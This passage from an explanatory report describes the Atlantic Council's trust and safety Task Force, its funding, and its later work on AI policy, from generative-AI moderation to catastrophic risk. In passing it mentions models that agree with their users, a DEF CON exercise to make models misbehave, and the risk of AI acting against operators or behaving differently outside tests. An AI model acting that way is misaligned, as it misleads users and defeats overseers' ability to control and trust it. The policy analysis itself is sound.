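The Task Force had forty members, including Duffy and Jackson. Nine of them formed a steering committee that helped set the Task Force's scope. The members worked in fields including trust and safety (preventing and handling harm to a platform's users), games, advertising, civil rights, children's rights, encryption and national security. They included executives from Roblox, Discord and OpenAI, and the heads of digital rights groups in Pakistan and Kenya. None of the forty was listed as a current employee of Meta, Google or TikTok, although a Google manager was among the 32 outside experts the Atlantic Council thanked by name. Fifteen organisations also contributed.

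The task force worked from January to May 2023, mostly through interviews, roundtables and document reviews. Duffy's staff combined the results into *Scaling Trust on the Web*, published on June 21. The meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule probably helped company staff speak candidly about their industry, but it also means that readers can't tell who disagreed with a finding, or how strongly. One disagreement does appear in a footnote. Members had not agreed that trust and safety was an adequate framework for designing the future web, or a better one than, say, human rights.

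#### What they found

The report has eight main findings. Members agreed that anything that happens offline will also happen online, and that a free society has to accept some of the resulting harm. But they didn't think this excused companies. They argued that a company that knows its users live in an unequal society should expect its product to spread that inequality unless it designs the product to prevent this.

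The most useful finding is about why companies spend too little on safety. A platform suffers only part of the harm that happens on it, so it has less reason than society to prevent that harm. Executives tend to see the safety team as an expense and have no standard measure of its performance. Rumman Chowdhury, a member who had led an AI ethics team at Twitter, said at the launch that when such a team does well, all it can show is that nothing bad happened. Venture capital investors rarely ask about safety.

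This diagnosis is broader than the one Jackson gave the Senate, where she traced many harms to advertising based on personal data. A games company that sells subscriptions could neglect safety for the same reasons as Facebook. If the Task Force was right, a privacy law would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Members expected the DSA to discourage neglect by companies. But they warned that companies might do only what the law required, and hire auditors instead of people who solve problems. They also feared that European rules would draw staff and money away from the most vulnerable communities, especially where people don't speak English. Jackson took up a closely related concern six months later in her work on language staffing.

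#### What they recommended

The main report lists 62 numbered items as recommendations, of which 42 are proposals and 20 are questions for research. At the launch, Duffy guessed that there were "sixty-three, sixty-eight" recommendations.

| Purpose | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct market failures and weak incentives | 6 | Studies of what major safety failures cost |
| Make trust and safety an independent profession | 16 | A common scale for rating harms, inspired by the one for software flaws |
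| Share knowledge between fields | 8 | A centre where platforms exchange information about threats |
| Protect the people and groups this work depends on | 7 | Support for civil society when a law requires consultation with it |
| Invest in future projects and research | 5 | A non-profit that supplies safety tools to smaller platforms |
| Answer open research questions | 20 | How disinformation spreads on networks without a central owner |

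The non-profit is among the most practical ideas. It would build open-source tools, or obtain them from large platforms, and distribute them free or cheaply. One tool could detect copies of harmful images that another service had already identified, so a small company would not have to build its own system. Other proposals are much vaguer, such as supporting "more T&S teams in key industries", and none of the 42 has a budget or a deadline.

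The six annexes cover the state of trust and safety, open tools, children's rights, games, networks such as Mastodon that consist of many separate servers, and lessons from cybersecurity together with a forecast about generative AI. The document runs to 150 pages, about fifty of them the main report, according to Techdirt's *Important And Needed New Report*. That title praises the report, but Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, was a member of the Task Force.

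After the Washington launch, where Jackson moderated a panel on national security, Duffy planned further events in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. The report mainly addressed foundations, so its effect should be judged by whether they paid for what it proposed. The launch documents are too early to show whether they did.

### Money and independence

The concerns about the Atlantic Council's donors apply to the Council as a whole. The initiative's own projects raise narrower questions.

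The Hewlett Foundation, a large American grant-maker, and Schmidt Futures, former Google chief Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, paid for the Task Force. Eli Sugarman, a fellow at Schmidt Futures, sat on its steering committee, so a funder's representative helped set the scope of a report about what funders should support. Executives from two firms that sell trust and safety services, Spectrum Labs and ActiveFence, were also members, and the report called for more investment in their field.

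The Council's answer to such concerns is its policy on intellectual independence. In the report, it states that the authors alone are responsible for the analysis and that donors do not determine the conclusions. The report's content gives this some support. It says that industry will probably be unable or unwilling to solve the main problems, and warns that companies could use outside vendors to shed responsibility for safety. It also proposes voluntary standards for those vendors. But the policy covers only conclusions, and a donor can also influence a report by helping to choose its question.

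The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, paid for the transparency coalition, and New Zealand's government contributed to the portal. Meta and Google provided the initial funding for the wider project to which the coalition belonged, so they helped pay for work on what companies like them should disclose. Their staff also sat on the advisory group. The main safeguard was that only civil society organisations sat on the steering group, so the companies could advise but had no vote on the steering group's decisions.

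## How artificial intelligence entered the agenda

In her Senate testimony of December 2021, Jackson included a few passages on an older kind of AI, software that sorts people and makes decisions about them. The initiative took up generative AI, which produces text and images, in 2023 through the Task Force. It later turned to chatbots and fake videos, and then to governments' own use of AI. Jackson's colleagues did much of this work, and her own published comments on AI are few and short.

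### Automated decisions in 2021

Jackson asked the senators to imagine someone whose fitness app suggests that they have stopped exercising, and whose records from a local bar's loyalty scheme suggest that they are drinking more. A bank's algorithm combines the two records, labels the customer a depressed alcoholic and refuses them a loan, which also damages their credit score. The customer may only have lost their watch and bought a few rounds for colleagues. Jackson credited the hypothetical example to a 2018 article by Martin Tisné in *MIT Technology Review*. She did not name a bank that had done this.

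Both records in the example are accurate, but the algorithm draws the wrong conclusion from them, so a law that only required companies to keep correct data would not help. The customer would probably never find out, since, as Jackson said, nobody tells people which opportunities they have lost because of an algorithm. The privacy law she wanted could keep the bar's records away from the bank, but it would do less to stop a bank from drawing the same conclusion from its own customers' card payments.

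She also described an app for making funny videos that might really be in the business of collecting images of faces to train algorithms. When companies train AI on personal data, a privacy law also regulates how they build it.

DFRLab's summary of the hearing includes a warning, absent from the written testimony, that people who think algorithms are infallible may defer to them on serious matters such as loans and criminal sentences. This differs from the bank's bad inference because it concerns the loan officer or judge who could have overruled the machine and didn't. Researchers call this problem automation bias, and it came up again in the initiative's work three years later.

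Jackson's last point about AI concerned foreign policy. A senior director at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, chaired the committee that sets global AI standards at the International Organization for Standardization. She offered this as a further sign of authoritarian influence over technical rules. It is fairly weak evidence by itself, because a chair can influence a committee's agenda but national standards bodies vote on the standards. Jackson also did not cite a standard that Huawei had skewed in China's favour.

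### The Task Force and generative AI

The Task Force published its report in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's public release. At the launch, Jackson named generative AI as one of three technologies likely to change the web, along with immersive technologies and decentralised networks. The Task Force dealt with generative AI mainly in the report's last annex, the Atlantic Council's *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023). The annex's nine contributors included Dave Willner of OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury. Jackson was not a contributor, so the annex can't be used as a statement of her opinions, although her project produced it.

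Only two of the annex's twelve pages are about AI. They begin with how generative AI reduces the money, time and skill needed to make a convincing fake. As a result, moderators have more material to check, and each fake is harder to recognise. The contributors were especially worried about video and voice, because people had not yet learned to doubt a video as they doubt text online.

They also thought trust and safety teams could use the same technology. A model could sort through suspect posts first, so human moderators would see less of the worst material. It could check content already online, or power a browser extension that put warning labels on probable fakes. Developers could also build limits into the models during training. One method uses people's ratings of a model's answers to shape its behaviour, and another uses a written set of principles.

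The most interesting suggestion is to use generative models to improve moderation in smaller languages. Platforms use classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories such as "threat" or "harmless", and need many labelled examples to train them. Smaller languages have few. A generative model could write and label more, cutting the time needed to train a classifier from weeks or months to hours. This would help with the language gaps that Jackson and two colleagues wrote about that December. But a model that works poorly in a language will write poor examples and label some of them wrongly, and a company with no staff who speak the language may not notice. The contributors did say that automated moderation needs robust human monitoring and auditing.

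The contributors also pointed out that online abuse is often a pattern of behaviour that can't be seen in a single post. Language models, they added, tend to agree with their users, have no internal model of what is true, and stop learning at a cut-off date. They concluded that the models suited fairly static tasks but would work poorly in changing social contexts. Many current systems can look up recent information, which weakens the objection about cut-off dates.

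All of this was forecasting, and the annex reports no tests of whether the defensive uses work. The question was still open in January 2026, when *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) described the defensive side as still "underexplored". The paper drew on 43 specialists in areas such as child safety, scams and violent extremism. Four of its five authors work at Google, which has good reason to know the answer because it both builds these models and moderates content.

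#### The launch panel

The Washington launch included a panel, without Jackson, on whether generative AI helps or harms trust and safety. According to the Atlantic Council's transcript, Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, worried that the rush of attention to existential risk was hiding harm that AI was already doing. Her examples, similar to those Jackson gave in 2021, were of software that affects who gets a job, a home, credit or insurance. She thought people could address both concerns, and argued that good rules for present uses would lay the groundwork for dealing with later ones.

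Chowdhury was more dismissive, thinking people were making the technology sound smarter than humans when the models were "quite limited". Models have since become far more capable, so that description is out of date. She also objected to sentences such as "AI does X", which she calls moral outsourcing, because people build these systems and should answer for what the systems do. That argument holds up better, since the makers of more powerful systems have more to answer for.

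The panel's most useful discussion was about audits, in which outsiders check an AI system. Givens said that firms auditing hiring software ran quick statistical tests for discrimination by race and gender but left out disability, because race and gender are easy to measure. An employer could pass such an audit and still break the Americans with Disabilities Act. She said generative AI is harder to audit because people often haven't agreed on a standard to check it against. For example, some companies forbid users to alter pictures of election candidates, while others might reasonably allow it for parody.

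Chowdhury feared that legislators would require audits before enough people knew how to conduct them. She was helping to organise a public exercise at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, in which thousands of people would try to make the major language models misbehave. She also wanted legal protection for outsiders who test models this way.

Matthew Soeth of Spectrum Labs argued that AI can help detect child grooming, because software that follows a whole conversation can spot deception building up even when no single message looks alarming. Chowdhury said her team at Twitter had studied posts that the company's system wrongly marked as toxic, and found many in which members of minorities were using old insults about themselves with pride. The system had detected the words without accounting for how people were using them. Soeth thought newer AI could take that context into account, though his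 company sold that kind of product.

### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. The same day, the Atlantic Council published *What does Biden's new executive order mean for the future of AI?*, which collected reactions from eleven of its experts, including Jackson. The G7 group of rich democracies had released a code of conduct for AI that morning, and Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety. Jackson thought the White House was trying to make its mark among these competing efforts, but she called the order "more than just posturing".

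Her reason was that the order required every government agency to examine where AI affected its own area of policy and regulation. Under this sectoral approach, a banking regulator, for example, would deal with lending algorithms, and a health regulator with diagnostic software. These agencies know their fields and already have legal powers, so they can act without waiting for Congress to create an AI regulator. Jackson also welcomed the order's references to data privacy and its call for legislation.

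The approach risks dividing responsibility, a problem Jackson had wanted a White House official to overcome. Her short comment on the order does not mention this risk, but Rachel Gillum, a DFRLab fellow who worked at the software company Salesforce, raised it on the same page. Gillum wanted more coordination between agencies to avoid fragmented policy and inconsistent enforcement.

Lloyd Whitman, who ran the Council's GeoTech Center, said the order had a more basic weakness because much of it would have no force until agencies wrote rules, which takes time. Courts could review those rules, and a later president could revoke them.

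Steven Tiell, a GeoTech fellow, was harsher. He called the order "vaporware", the software industry's word for a product that a company announces and never delivers. A year earlier, the White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covered matters such as notifying people about automated systems and letting them opt out. Tiell said the order replaced this rights-based approach with one based mainly on risk, and didn't mention consent, redress or transparency. He seems to have overstated this, since Carole House, another of the experts, counted transparency among the order's priorities. But his main complaint is a serious one for a programme built around human rights. If a rule only requires companies to make harm less likely, someone who is refused a loan has no right to invoke.

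Jackson and the two critics disagreed less than their words suggest. She claimed only that the order gave the United States a basis for the "hard conversations" it needed, while Whitman and Tiell doubted that those conversations would lead to lasting rules. Whitman's doubt proved right when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Tiell was only partly right, because the order had called for a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden issued in October 2024.

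### The EU's AI Act

European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. It bans some uses of AI, sets duties for others it classes as high risk, and allows for large fines. Within days, the Atlantic Council published *The EU made a deal on AI rules*, in which Jackson mostly urged patience. She wrote that nobody outside the talks had seen the final text, so readers should be sceptical of definitive judgements.

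She advised watching the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act more closely. Both already covered some AI, such as the algorithms that rank posts and products, and the EU was still deciding what companies would have to disclose under them. She expected those disclosure rules to set a global standard and to influence how the AI Act worked in practice. She said little about the AI Act's merits, which was reasonable because she could not yet read it. She expected it to take two years to come into force, but the first bans applied from February 2025, about fourteen months after her prediction, and most of the other duties were due to follow in stages.

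Jackson returned to her first recommendation of 2021, saying the United States still had to work out how to pass a comprehensive privacy law "to even have a shot at meaningfully engaging" on AI. This fits her earlier examples, in which companies used personal data both to train algorithms and to judge people. A privacy law is a less obvious answer to other problems that came with generative AI, such as convincing fake videos of politicians, which people can make from public footage.

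Her colleague Konstantinos Komaitis welcomed the mandatory transparency rules that negotiators had announced but thought the exceptions dangerous. The negotiators meant to ban software that reads people's emotions at work and in schools, yet police could still use it. There were similar exceptions for sorting people by physical characteristics, and another for governments on national security grounds. Komaitis feared that the exceptions would permit mass surveillance and that other countries would take Europe's law as a model.

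### The national security memorandum

The initiative's most detailed work on AI also centred on exceptions for security. Biden's memorandum of October 24, 2024 set out how American defence and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. Its three aims were to lead the world in developing safe AI, use it for national security, and build international agreement on how to govern it. The initiative asked ten experts, including Komaitis, Tiell and Iria Puyosa, to comment on the text, and DFRLab published their markup on January 17, 2025.

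The experts praised the memorandum's commitment to responsible use and its rules for managing risk. They also liked the requirement that agencies publish unclassified reports and involve officials responsible for privacy and civil liberties. Secret programmes are hard for outsiders to check, so even a partial public report is worth having. According to the summary in DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*, they had four concerns:

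- Some key terms, such as "national security systems", were so broad that agencies might apply the rules inconsistently.
- Training and guidance for staff might not be enough to prevent automation bias or deliberate misuse.
- Some of the bans on particular uses were narrow and might miss wider legal and ethical problems.
- Agencies might depend too heavily on AI, and needed clearer guidelines on human oversight.

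The concerns about staff training and dependence on AI resemble the warning against assuming that algorithms are infallible, which DFRLab attributed to Jackson in 2021. The stakes are higher in intelligence work, because someone wrongly flagged as a threat may never learn of it, while a customer wrongly refused a loan can try another bank. The summary does not attribute views to individual experts or indicate whether any of them disagreed.

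Jackson was neither a contributor nor a signatory, and the Council had advertised her post the month before. Graham Brookie and Kenton Thibaut, the initiative's senior fellow on China, signed the summary. They misdated Biden's executive order to April 2024, although Brookie had commented on it the day it came out in October 2023. The mistake does not affect the experts' analysis.

The timing probably affected it more. The markup appeared almost three months after the memorandum and three days before Trump took office. Brookie and Thibaut wrote that the experts had commented on principles to "carry forward" rather than on the memorandum as a policy vehicle, which suggests the two thought the memorandum might not last.

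President Trump issued his own memorandum in June 2026. The experts' concerns raise questions about which systems it covers, what it forbids, how agencies must train their staff, and when a person has to make the decision. The Atlantic Council's list of DFRLab's recent work, which runs to September 2026, contains no markup that answers them. It does include expert commentary, dated June 3, on an AI executive order Trump had recently signed.

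### From rights to catastrophic risk

The same list shows how far the subject had spread by 2026. It covers the whole lab, but several contributors held posts in the initiative. Mark Scott wrote about EU rules on AI and health data in April. In July, Komaitis argued that countries might gain more by working together within their regions to build AI trust and safety expertise than by each founding an isolated national institution. Eto Buziashvili examined Russia's attempt to sell "sovereign AI" abroad after a new law had put Russian models under state control. This concern resembles Jackson's earlier one about Chinese networks, but it involves AI models rather than cables. In January, DFRLab also published an investigation by Thibaut into how Chinese state media and fake accounts were promoting stories of American decline during a dispute over Venezuela.

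Most of this work is about people's rights, governments' own use of AI, and international rules and rivalry. Until 2026, very little of it dealt with loss of control, the danger that operators will be unable to stop an advanced AI system from acting against their wishes. Givens mentioned existential risk at the 2023 launch mainly to ask for more attention to other harms. Among those who reacted to Biden's order, Maia Hamin of the Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative came closest to discussing loss of control. She hoped the order would lead to testing of highly capable models before release, including tests of systems that can act on their own.

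Jackson has not discussed loss of control in her published comments on AI. In her reaction to the AI Act, she called AI a "widespread and often speculative technology" but did not explain the phrase, so it is not evidence of a position on catastrophic risk.

Givens's argument that rules for present uses lay the groundwork for later ones is the best defence of the initiative's priorities. Regulators who learn to audit hiring software will have staff, legal powers and experience that they can use on other systems. But their auditing methods will only partly apply. An auditor can compare a hiring program's decisions with discrimination law, but to judge the risk of losing control of a system, the auditor has to know whether it would behave the same way outside the test.

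In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collected experts' views on new commitments from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and on the risk to humanity. A day later Thibaut published the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full headline adds that readers should not count the two presidents out either. By then, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' next meeting. Catastrophic risk is broader than loss of control, since it also includes people using AI to do enormous harm. But Thibaut, whose programme began with privacy and social media, was now writing about whether the United States and China would slow AI down.
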